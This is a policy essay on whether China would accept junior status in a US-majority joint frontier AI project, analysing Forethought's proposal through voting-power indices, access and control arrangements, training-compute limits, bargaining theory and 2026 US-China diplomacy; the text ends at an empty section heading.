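# Whether China Would Accept Junior Status in a Joint Frontier AI Project

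## The question and the kinds of joint AI project proposed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, reason about science and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of them. Developers train a model by running a very large amount of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs are good. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference both need computing power, or compute, which in practice comes from warehouses full of specialised chips.

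Model weights are a file, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. A leader could therefore share each new model with its rival at almost no cost and still keep it, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. Chips can't be copied this way, and the US government decides which American chips China may buy. A country with a ten-thousandth of its rival's compute can run roughly a ten-thousandth as many copies of the same model, so a promise to share a model is worth much less if no chips come with it. The leader has a different worry, which is that it cannot take back weights once another state has them.

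Several writers have proposed that states stop competing to build frontier AI and instead build it in a joint project that they fund, oversee and own together. They hope that a project with no close rival could slow down when a model looked dangerous. But the United States, the presumed leader, is unlikely to accept a design in which the other members can outvote it on ordinary business. China, the presumed runner-up, would then join as a junior member, meaning that it could not make or block the main decisions alone while another member could. The question here is whether China would join on those terms, and the answer depends a good deal on which kind of joint project is proposed.

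### Three proposals that are easy to confuse

The proposal that most plainly gives China a junior role is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks humans can do, more cheaply than the people who do them now. His model is Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founding countries would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which he picks because the chip supply chain depends on them. The founders would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would happen otherwise,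 and would hire one or more existing AI companies to build the system. Members would agree to do no frontier training outside the project without its approval. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry most decisions by itself.

MacAskill wants China to join. His draft treaty lists it among the states to invite, and he leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely. He does not make China a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse, but China could buy a stake later, along with other non-founders. But he also treats China as a possible outsider in the same note. One benefit he lists for the United States is that chip-producing countries would promise not to supply states that fall out of "good standing" with the project, and his examples of such states are China and Russia. He says that, compared with a global project under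 the United Nations, his design is less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict, but has the advantage of making fewer concessions to authoritarian countries.

China could also stay out of the project but stop training frontier models. It would then count as a non-member in good standing and receive restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it neither joined nor stopped training, it would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

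Forethought's argument for accepting a minority share is that if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, countries that stay out would have almost no control over it, get few of the benefits, and at worst lose all power over their own future. This is a strong argument for Canada or the Netherlands, since neither has a frontier programme that could plausibly win. It is a good deal weaker for a country that has one, because joining means shutting that programme down or putting it under the project's supervision. China is the clearest such case, and MacAskill does not discuss it separately. He also calls the note work in progress, on a line of research he does not plan to pursue, and expects to be wrong on the specifics, so 52% should not be read as a negotiating position. But his reason for an American majority would probably hold even if the number changed. He thinks the most likely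 alternative to any international project is American domination, and that Washington would not give that up for less than control of most decisions.

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, argue that a state falling behind in a race for decisive military technology has a strong incentive to attack while it still can. In their view, disarmament, which worked to some extent for nuclear weapons, would fail for AI because countries would also have to give up the cures and wealth that frontier models produce. Sharing models would remove the danger, since neither side gains a decisive advantage from a model that both have, but either government could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American lab and a leading Chinese lab (they suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek), with enough talent and government money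 that no secret project could beat the merged lab, and splitting the use of the results about evenly.

In a lab of equals, no country is junior on paper. But Goldstein and Salib do not settle who would direct the lab or where its computers would be, and a merged lab in California under an American director could leave China junior in practice. Still, the United States would surely be harder to persuade than China, because it would be giving up a lead. A lab of equals matters here as a counter-offer China might make if it turned down a minority share, but it is little help in judging whether China would accept a junior role.

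In May 2026, hours before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested an AI governance body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that one route would be to link the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, with the AI safety institutes that other countries are creating. It describes the body as "led by the U.S.", with China as a member. The body would not develop AI itself, so a junior member would give up far less than a junior partner in a joint project. China would keep its labs, chips and models, and would submit them to common standards. Beijing's acceptance of such a body would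 therefore not show whether it would take a minority stake in a project that closed its own frontier programme.

### Where the two governments stand in late 2026

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to little on AI beyond talking about it. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI; its spokesman, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), called the countries "two leading AI powers". On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. Those talks did not cover US export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). When Xi visited Washington a few days later, both governments announced a standing dialogue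 on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is named the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text, after Trump's preferred word for AI, and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

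The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In his address there, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major operation should go ahead without a human. The evidence for this understanding is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains it. According to Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account has the two countries keeping AI under human control but names no limits on military systems. At the end of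 the month neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump did soften his tone after the summit. He told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

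None of this is a joint project. In a dialogue, two separate programmes exchange information, and an incident channel assumes that each side will keep building systems the other might need warning about. No official of either government is publicly known to have proposed building frontier AI together, and the signs from the American side point against it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump does not want to share the US lead and that the experts it interviewed do not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in the article, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent.

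Meanwhile the United States is strengthening ties with its partners without China. On 15 November it signed a declaration in San Francisco with nine other countries on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains for AI. The signatories listed in ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* include five of MacAskill's nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The declaration does not commit them to build any AI together, but if a US-majority project ever came about, it might well grow out of a group like this one. China would then be applying to join a body whose founders had first organised without it.

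### Inferring an answer to an offer nobody has made

China counts as the trailing power mostly because American officials say so and because the United States restricts its access to chips. Trump ranks the United States first and China second, with no other country close. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" on chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The best American chip China can buy is Nvidia's H200, which requires a licence and which Bessent calls second-tier. He adds that China orders few of them because it is trying to build its own. These officials have an interest in saying this, since an administration that restricts chip sales has reason to say the restrictions work. Beijing does not concede that China is behind when it refers to two leading AI powers.

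Whether China expects to stay behind matters more for now than how far behind it is. McGuire thinks the United States keeps an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China might welcome a minority share if it expected to trail permanently, but if it expected to catch up within a few years, accepting one would mean giving up future equality. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, China could be bound by the interim arrangements until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes sooner.

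No one has offered China junior status in a joint frontier AI project, so the evidence on whether it would accept is indirect. It consists of what China would gain or lose by joining, what its officials say about related subjects, and what trailing states did when they faced similar choices. Estimates of China's gains and losses depend on guesses about how fast each side will advance, and Chinese leaders may guess differently from outsiders. Official statements were made in other contexts. For example, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but that statement did not address who should own it. Precedents are firmer evidence because states actually made the choice, but the stakes were seldom comparable.

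Some of the most relevant precedents are recent and small. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. China lost very little when the channel ended, but as a junior member of a joint project it would rely on American promises for far longer, with its own frontier programme closed or under supervision.

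Attitudes in 2026 may also be a limited guide to how China would respond. MacAskill argues that governments would behave quite differently than they do today if they believed that AGI was near and that another state would reach it first. I think anyone predicting China's answer has to accept this.

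## What junior status means in votes, access and control

Junior status, as defined so far, depends only on who can make or block the main decisions alone. A state deciding whether to join would care more broadly about its votes, access and control. Votes give it a say in what the project does. Access means use of the models and a share of the profits. Control means physical possession of the chips and model weights, or of the keys and switches needed to run them. A member can be strong in one of these and weak in another.

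Suppose a member holds 40% of the votes in a project whose major decisions need a two-thirds majority, but its companies and ministries may not use the models and it receives no profits. It is not junior under the definition, because it can block any major decision. But it has helped pay for AI that only others can use. It could perhaps trade its veto for access later, but it would have no access until the other members agreed.

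A member could receive every model on the same day as the leader, along with its full share of the profits, but have no votes. It would be junior under the definition, although it might be content for years. The other members would decide what the models refuse to do, when to train the next one, and whether this member keeps receiving them. If it uses the models over the internet, on computers in the leader's territory, the leader could end its access within hours. If it has its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run them, the leader can withhold only later models. The value of access therefore depends a good deal on who controls the weights and chips, which a count of votes would not show.

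### How Forethought divides the votes

In Forethought's design, votes are allocated by equity, which members get by investing in the project. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for all countries in good standing, half split equally by country and half by population. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to non-founders, including China.

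China could therefore buy at most 23%, and only by outbidding the European Union, every other non-founding country and the large companies that may also buy. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends hold, so 23% of one such run would cost about $230 billion. China might also receive a share of the reserved 10%, but with about a sixth of the world's people, its share would be less than one percentage point. The calculations below leave out that share and otherwise assume the best case for China, in which it buys all 23%.

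Most decisions need only the simple majority that the United States already has, so China's 23% would never affect their outcome. Forethought intends this. The introduction to its *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as letting the United States "call the shots day to day" while other countries have real influence over a small number of decisions.

Those few decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include:

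- which company builds the AI;
- limits on the "model spec", the document that sets out how a model should behave;
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights;
- whether to exclude a state that wants to join, and whether a non-member is in good standing;
- enforcement of the project's agreements, and amendments to the treaty itself.

The United States can't pass any of these alone, but it can block all of them, because everyone else together has only 48%. China can't block any of them alone, because that takes more than a third of the votes and China has 23%. The United States and the other founders together have 67%, just over two-thirds, so when they agree they can outvote China on every item in the list, including an amendment to the treaty under which it joined. By contrast, China has a lone veto over the biggest decisions of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which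 it founded.

### Why 23% of the votes is not 23% of the power

A member's voting weight is the share of votes it holds, and its voting power is how often its vote changes the result. The two can differ a lot. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) gives the example of Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of what became the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes, and a measure needed 12 to pass. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes for a measure. Each of those five members had two or four votes, so their total was always even, and under that rule Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

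The usual measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer who worked it out in the 1960s. A member is decisive in a combination of yes votes if the proposal passes with its vote and would fail without it. A member's index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

For a major decision in MacAskill's project, treat the voters as four blocs: the United States (52), the other founders (15), China (23) and the countries in good standing (10). No measure passes without the United States. With it, a measure needs about 15 more points, which either the other founders or China can supply and the countries in good standing cannot, since 52 and 10 make only 62. Six combinations pass:

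- the United States with the other founders;
- the United States with China;
- each of those two pairs with the countries in good standing added;
- the United States, the other founders and China;
- all four blocs.

The United States is decisive in all six winning coalitions. The other founders are decisive in the two that include them but not China, and China is decisive in the two that include it but not the other founders. The countries in good standing are never decisive. There are ten decisive votes, so the index is 60% for the United States, 20% for the other founders, 20% for China and zero for the countries in good standing.

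So China's 23% would give it exactly the same power that the other founders get from 15%. In both cases where China's vote is decisive, the United States wants a measure that its own allies oppose, and China would be choosing whether the American proposal passes. It could never carry a proposal of its own against American opposition. Felsenthal and Machover describe a refinement by the sociologist James Coleman that separates the power to prevent a measure from the power to bring one about. On his measure the United States has complete power to prevent, because all six passing combinations fail without its vote. Two of the six fail without China's vote.

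These figures depend only on the voting rule and treat each government's vote as a coin toss. Felsenthal and Machover defend that assumption as the right way to compare rules, but they say that real influence also depends on diplomacy, political weight and what each member wants. America's allies would probably side with Washington more often than chance on most matters, and China's vote would then count for less than the index suggests. It would count for more on a question that split the allies from Washington, which could well happen over whether to deploy a model that some of them thought dangerous.

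### What the founders' second vote does to China

In the summary and explanatory table of his note, MacAskill requires major decisions to have two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The draft treaty in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but it makes a large difference to China, which is not a founder.

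If the other eight founders vote together, the condition leaves China with no power. A measure they oppose has at most one founder behind it, so it fails however many votes China adds. A measure that they and the United States support already has 67% of the votes, so it passes without China's. The United States and the eight as a bloc then each have half the power, as the last column of this table shows.

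| Voting bloc | Share of votes | Power, simple majority | Power, two-thirds of votes | Power, two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Other eight founders, voting together | 15% | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| China | 23% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

China regains a little power if the founders split. MacAskill doesn't divide the 15% among the eight, so suppose that each holds an equal share, a bit under 2%. If one of them dissents, the United States and the other seven have 65.1%, which is not enough without either China or the countries in good standing. The same holds with two or three dissenters. With four, only five founders remain in favour and the measure fails however China votes. So China's vote would matter if one, two or three of America's allies dissented and the countries in good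 standing also withheld their support.

Adding the founders' condition to the draft treaty's voting rule would cut China's voting power by about two-thirds. Felsenthal and Machover warn that the Banzhaf index is unsuited to comparing two rules because it only shows how members stand relative to one another under a single rule. They recommend an older measure by Lionel Penrose, the fraction of all the ways the others could vote in which a given member's vote would change the result. With ten other voters (the nine founders, and the countries in good standing as one bloc), there are 1,024 ways. China would be decisive in 292 of them, or about 29%, under the draft treaty's rule, and in 92, or 9%, with the founders' condition added. Under that condition each of the eight smaller founders would be decisive in 106, so New Zealand, with less than 2% of the votes, would have slightly more power than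 China with 23%.

Even 9% may be too high, because it isn't clear that the countries in good standing would vote at all. Seats on the project's board go only to countries that have put up more than 1% of the investment, and the countries in good standing receive their reserved equity as a gift. If that 10% does not vote and drops out of the total, the United States and any five other founders, the number that the founders' condition requires, would hold about 61 of the remaining 90 points, or 68%. Every measure that met the condition would then already have enough votes, so China's would never matter, even with the founders voting separately.

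Shares bought by companies raise a similar problem. Companies and individuals would receive profits but no votes, so a Chinese firm that bought shares would earn money for China without giving it more votes. Each share a company bought would also be one the Chinese government could not buy. If the project counts only voting shares, these purchases would raise the American percentage. For example, if companies bought 12 of the 23 points, China bought the other 11, and the reserved 10% did not vote, the United States would hold 52 of 78 voting points. That is exactly two-thirds, enough under the draft treaty to pass major decisions alone.

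Something similar could happen before China joined. If unsold shares don't count either, the founders and the reserved 10% make up 77 points at the start, and the American 52 points are 67.5% of that total. Washington alone could then exclude China from membership, unless the founders' condition applied. The draft treaty does not settle how to count shares that carry no vote. A treaty lawyer would probably close such gaps early. But the founders could outvote China by only a third of a point, so the wording of these clauses would decide whether China had some influence over major decisions or none.

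### What China could use and what it could hold

China would do best on profits. Each member's share is proportional to its investment, so China would earn the same return per dollar as the United States, and 23% of the profits from the world's only AGI project could be a very large sum.

Use of the models is less certain. Countries in good standing may buy access to the models the project makes available through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Members get this access too, and the draft treaty also lists a share of the profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips, with Nvidia's H100 as the minimum. It does not give members a right to use the project's strongest models before they are generally available. Deployment is a major decision, so the United States and the other founders could keep a model inside the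 project for as long as they agreed to. China already has a route to the H200, a better chip than the H100, so the chip clause would help it only if "frontier" came to mean the newest chips and the sales did not depend on licences from Washington.

China would have no control over the project, whatever it paid. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half on the territory of other founders. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that, if this proved technically possible, nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. One option MacAskill suggests is Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that, for example, any six of nine people can rebuild it but any five learn nothing about it. He wants the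 kill switches and the shared encryption in case the United States tries to seize the data centres once it has AGI. These measures would protect founders such as Canada and Japan, but they would not directly protect China, which would have neither a switch nor a piece of the key.

The founders might not get all of these controls either. MacAskill's proposal includes the kill switches and the divided key, but his draft treaty does not. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the switches. Under his milder alternative, each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own. Extending this to China would give it some control, but the alternative as written covers only founders.

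Control also belongs to whoever runs the system from day to day. MacAskill's examples of companies the project might hire, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are all American-owned. His model for the project is Intelsat, which an American company, COMSAT, managed for its first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, even though members' votes were based on their use of the satellites.

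### What China would give up

Under the draft treaty, members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations (arithmetic steps such as multiplications, a common measure of compute) without the project's approval. The project would also inspect approved runs to check that the member was not giving its model the ability to do AI research largely by itself. MacAskill's summary describes the promise as a ban on all frontier training outside the project, but under the draft treaty a Chinese lab could in principle get permission to build a very large model for medicine, for example. It could not get permission for a model that can automate AI research, which is what a trailing power would most want if it hoped to overtake the leader. So even under the draft treaty's milder terms, China would give up its independent frontier programme.

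It would not have to do so at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, took about 1.5×10^25 operations to train, and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 3.6×10^24. The treaty's limit is about 67 times the first figure and nearly 280 times the second. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 5×10^26, half the limit. Epoch labels its estimates for Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 as speculative, and Chinese labs may have trained larger models since.

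However, the compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a developer starting from Grok 4 would reach 10^27 operations in about five months, and one starting from Qwen3-Max would reach it in a little over two and a half years, around the spring of 2028. A fixed limit also covers more models every year. The first model above 10^26 operations appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Far fewer models would exceed 10^27, but their number would also grow fast. A limit that applied only to China's largest project in 2028 could cover a good part of its commercial AI industry a few years later.

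MacAskill expects the limit to change as developers learn to get more out of the same compute, and he leaves the changes to the project. His list of major decisions includes neither changing the limit nor approving a training run, so a simple majority would presumably settle both. The United States, with 52% of the vote, could then lower the limit until it covered every Chinese model, or reject each Chinese application, without any other member's support. China could argue that a new limit amounts to a treaty amendment and so needs a two-thirds majority, but that would help only if one of the founders took its side. American training runs above the limit would also need approval, but the United States could grant it with its own votes.

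## When joining as a junior is better than staying out

A government weighing an offer of junior membership has to compare the value of joining, allowing for the chance that the other members break their promises, with its outside option, which is what it can expect if it refuses. It should join if

q × K + (1 − q) × B > O

where q is its confidence that the others will keep their promises, K is the value of membership if they do, B is what it is left with if they don't, and O is the outside option. Solving for q gives the confidence it needs, which is (O − B) / (K − B).

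Suppose, for illustration, that parity with the United States is worth 50 to China, following behind is worth 20, and China gives itself a 20% chance of parity if it stays out. Staying out is then worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20, or 26. Joining is worth 35 if the United States keeps its promises but only 5 if it breaks them, because China would by then have given up its own frontier programme. For joining to be worthwhile, China needs to be at least (26 − 5) / (35 − 5), or 70%, confident in those promises. The table changes one assumption at a time.

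| Change to the example | Outside option | Confidence China needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 70% |
| Following is worth 10 instead of 20 | 18 | 43% |
| The chance of parity is 40% instead of 20% | 32 | 90% |
| Joining costs 5 in prestige, whether or not the promises hold | 26 | 87% |

At a 50% chance of parity, staying out is worth 35, the same as membership with every promise kept, so no guarantee could make joining the better choice.

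This calculation values a gamble at its average outcome. But the worst result of staying out is 20 and the worst result of joining is 5, so a leadership that cared mostly about avoiding disaster would want more than 70% confidence before joining. It would also care a lot about softening the worst result. If China still had 15 after a broken promise, the required confidence would fall from 70% to 55%.

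### What pressure does to the answer

Under Forethought's design, a country that keeps training frontier models outside the project loses all AI-related trade with the members. A penalty like this makes staying out as a follower worth less. If it cut that value from 20 to 10, a China that was 60% confident in American promises would switch from refusing to join to accepting.

However, the penalty might also lower China's confidence. Chinese leaders would have just seen the United States use China's dependence on foreign technology against it, and they would be deciding whether to become more dependent. If their confidence fell from 60% to 40%, they would refuse with or without the penalty. In the example, each point that Washington takes off the value of China's outside option lowers the confidence China needs by about 3.3 percentage points, so pressure makes joining more attractive only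 if it lowers China's actual confidence by less than that. Nobody has measured how much confidence falls under such pressure.

Chinese officials seem to expect countries that lead in AI to use their advantage to shut others out. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* reports that in September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that countries ahead in AI may cite national security to restrict technology, and may "monopolize" industry standards. In July, Xi had complained about countries that put their own security above that of others, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Xi Touts Open-Source AI and Takes a Swipe at U.S. Dominance*. Neither was discussing a joint project, and Xi was also courting developing countries that resent American controls, but a junior member would have to trust the leader not to use its advantage this way.

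### Why a fair promise may be worth little

The leader might break its promises out of bad faith, but political scientists have described a commitment problem that can arise without it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, reasons that because war causes losses on both sides, there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If one state would win a war with 60% probability, and fighting would cause each side losses worth a tenth of what is at stake, then any settlement that gives the first state between 50% and 70% of the stakes leaves both better off. Fearon argues that rational states miss such settlements essentially because each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or because one of them would later have an incentive to break the deal.

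Racing also wastes value, so something similar should hold for a joint project. Suppose AI is worth 100 to the two countries if they build it together. If they race, the United States can secure 55 and China 26, and the other 19 is wasted. Both would prefer a split of 65 to 35. But China has to close its frontier programme to get its 35, and the United States could then secure perhaps 90 alone. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a state can credibly promise at most what remains after it takes all it can secure alone. Here that is 10, including any upfront payment from the United States. China can get 26 by refusing, so it refuses, and both countries end up worse off than under the split.

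Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what there is to divide minus what each side can secure alone. In the example, the surplus is 19 and the shift is 35, from 55 to 90. Neither side has lied or misjudged the other. Fearon points out that this kind of distrust comes from the situation and persists even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly. The model assumes that the leader takes everything it can, but an American government that cared about its reputation with its allies, or needed Chinese cooperation on something else, might take less.

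Fearon's example of a deal that fails this way resembles China's position. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A concession matters most when it means giving up a source of bargaining power, such as a frontier AI programme.

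Joining might be easier for China to accept if it gave up power gradually. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also affects who would win a war. If each small concession changes the odds only slightly, they never fight. They fight when one concession changes the odds sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. Powell adds that the change has to be large if war destroys a fixed share of the benefits. If a fifth is lost, the chance of winning has to shift by about 25 percentage points. Forethought's treaty would restrict China little at first, because its limit on training is far above the largest known Chinese models. But the United States could probably lower the limit with its own votes, which could turn a slow concession into a sudden one. Even slow concessions are not much comfort to the weaker side, because in the model the stronger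 state keeps demanding more, each time as much as the weaker one would give up rather than fight.

Fearon also notes that a state that is growing stronger can gain by handing over some of its new strength, because this may keep its rival from attacking. European powers did something like this when a state that gained territory let the others make compensating gains. An American government that wanted China to sign might therefore do better to leave China with some chips and model weights of its own than to promise it more votes.

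### Waiting, and guessing the size of the lead

China's answer would also depend on when the offer came. If it expects to catch up, it has a reason to wait for better terms. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (roughly "from technological change to global governance"), argues that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing, and cites the Chinese model Kimi K3, which placed fourth in one independent ranking of 189 models. The political economist Di Dongsheng believes that America's "AI bubble" will burst and that Chinese AI companies are more resilient, according to an introduction to his essay *China's AI Strategy*. If he is right, the American lead could shrink without any Chinese breakthrough. Chinese AI executives, however, are concerned that they will struggle to close the gap without the best chips and chipmaking equipment, Hindustan Times reported in July.

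If China were falling behind, it would find the same offer more attractive but might not get it. Suppose that the United States could secure 85 alone and China 8. Cooperation would then add only 7 of the 100, and an American president would have to defend sharing the technology with a rival for that gain. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington in 2026 how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. If no lead would make the United States feel safe enough to share, a trailing China might not get an offer while it still wanted one.

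The two governments may also disagree about how far behind China is. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about even odds if it attacked at once. Fearon observes that their estimates of winning added up to more than 100%, so each expected more from war than the other would concede. Japan knew much better than Russia how good its army had become, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder for Japan. Similarly, if the United States expected to secure 70 out of 100 alone and China expected to secure 40, no division could satisfy both.

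China has reasons to overstate its AI capabilities when bargaining over votes and to understate them when Washington is deciding whether to tighten export controls. American companies and officials also have reasons to exaggerate China's progress in some arguments and their own lead in others. Qian finds that Americans often count Chinese ambitions as achievements and worry about a secret advantage that benchmarks don't capture.

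With this kind of uncertainty, any single offer risks being refused or being more generous than necessary. If China is 80% confident that the United States will keep its promises, the original offer is worth 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 5, or 29, to it. China accepts if it privately puts its chance of parity at 20%, which makes staying out worth 26, and refuses if it puts that chance at 40%, which makes staying out worth 32. To win over the more optimistic China, the United States would have to raise the value of kept promises from 35 to nearly 39, which would be more than it needed to offer if China were in fact pessimistic. Powell describes this trade-off as typical of bargaining under private information, and the best offer for the side making it usually carries some risk of refusal.

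Still, hidden information is probably a smaller obstacle here than the commitment problem, which would remain even if both governments knew everything about each other's programmes. Powell notes, following Fearon's work on civil wars, that after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength well, so hidden information doesn't explain long conflicts well. Anyone can download and test many of the leading Chinese models, though Chinese developers keep some models and chip stocks hidden.

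### What second place is worth

The value of staying out depends heavily on how China would fare as a follower, and people disagree most about this. Goldstein and Salib hold that second place could mean annihilation in a war against a rival with unassailable AI-powered military dominance. Some Chinese scholars describe a less extreme danger. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University, Qi Haotian argues that AI-assisted reconnaissance and strike systems could let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. A weaker side that doubted its ability to strike back might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them.

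Joining looks much better if coming second alone is worth only 5, no more than being betrayed as a member. China's outside option then drops to 14, and it needs only 30% confidence that it won't be betrayed. It would hesitate only because it still had some chance of reaching parity on its own.

But this view also makes a deal harder. The decisive dominance that China feared would be just as valuable to the United States, which would be more tempted to break its promises. A desperate China would also have a third choice, to attack or sabotage the American programme before it was too late. Fearon's account of preventive war shows how this could happen even if China expected no attack. He argues that a declining state fights because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies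 his theory to a race for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. It concludes that the commitment problem, more than hidden information, creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before either side builds superintelligence. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge disagreement over whether a trailing country could disable a leader's AI without starting a full-scale war. If China couldn't, the threat of sabotage would do little to improve its outside option.

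The opposite view is that a follower gets most of the benefit. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* that the United States may lead at the frontier while China still gains enormous leverage by making capable AI cheap, open and ubiquitous. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, also expects the countries that put AI to work successfully to lead the AI revolution. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, former head of Google's China operations, doubts that there is a single "grand prize" for reaching AGI first, according to Hindustan Times. The economic argument is fairly strong, because a factory or hospital gains from AI that is good enough for the job, and a model that is some months old may well be. A follower can also learn from the leader's models, for instance by distillation, which means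 training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If following is worth 30 in the example, China's outside option rises to 34 and it needs 97% confidence to join.

Mythos fits neither view neatly. Beijing was alarmed when Anthropic released the system, which finds security flaws automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). By August the Chinese company Z.AI said it had done so. If that is true, China was exposed for only a few months. But Beijing evidently thought a gap of that length mattered in computer security, whatever it meant for factories.

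Most of the disagreement over the value of second place is about whether a lead in AI keeps growing. If frontier models can do most of the work of building their successors, a lead of a few months today could become impossible to close. If progress slows, or ideas spread quickly between countries, a follower stays close behind. Second place is worth almost nothing to someone who thinks the first outcome is likely, and almost as much as parity to someone who thinks the second is.

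### What Chinese leaders appear to believe

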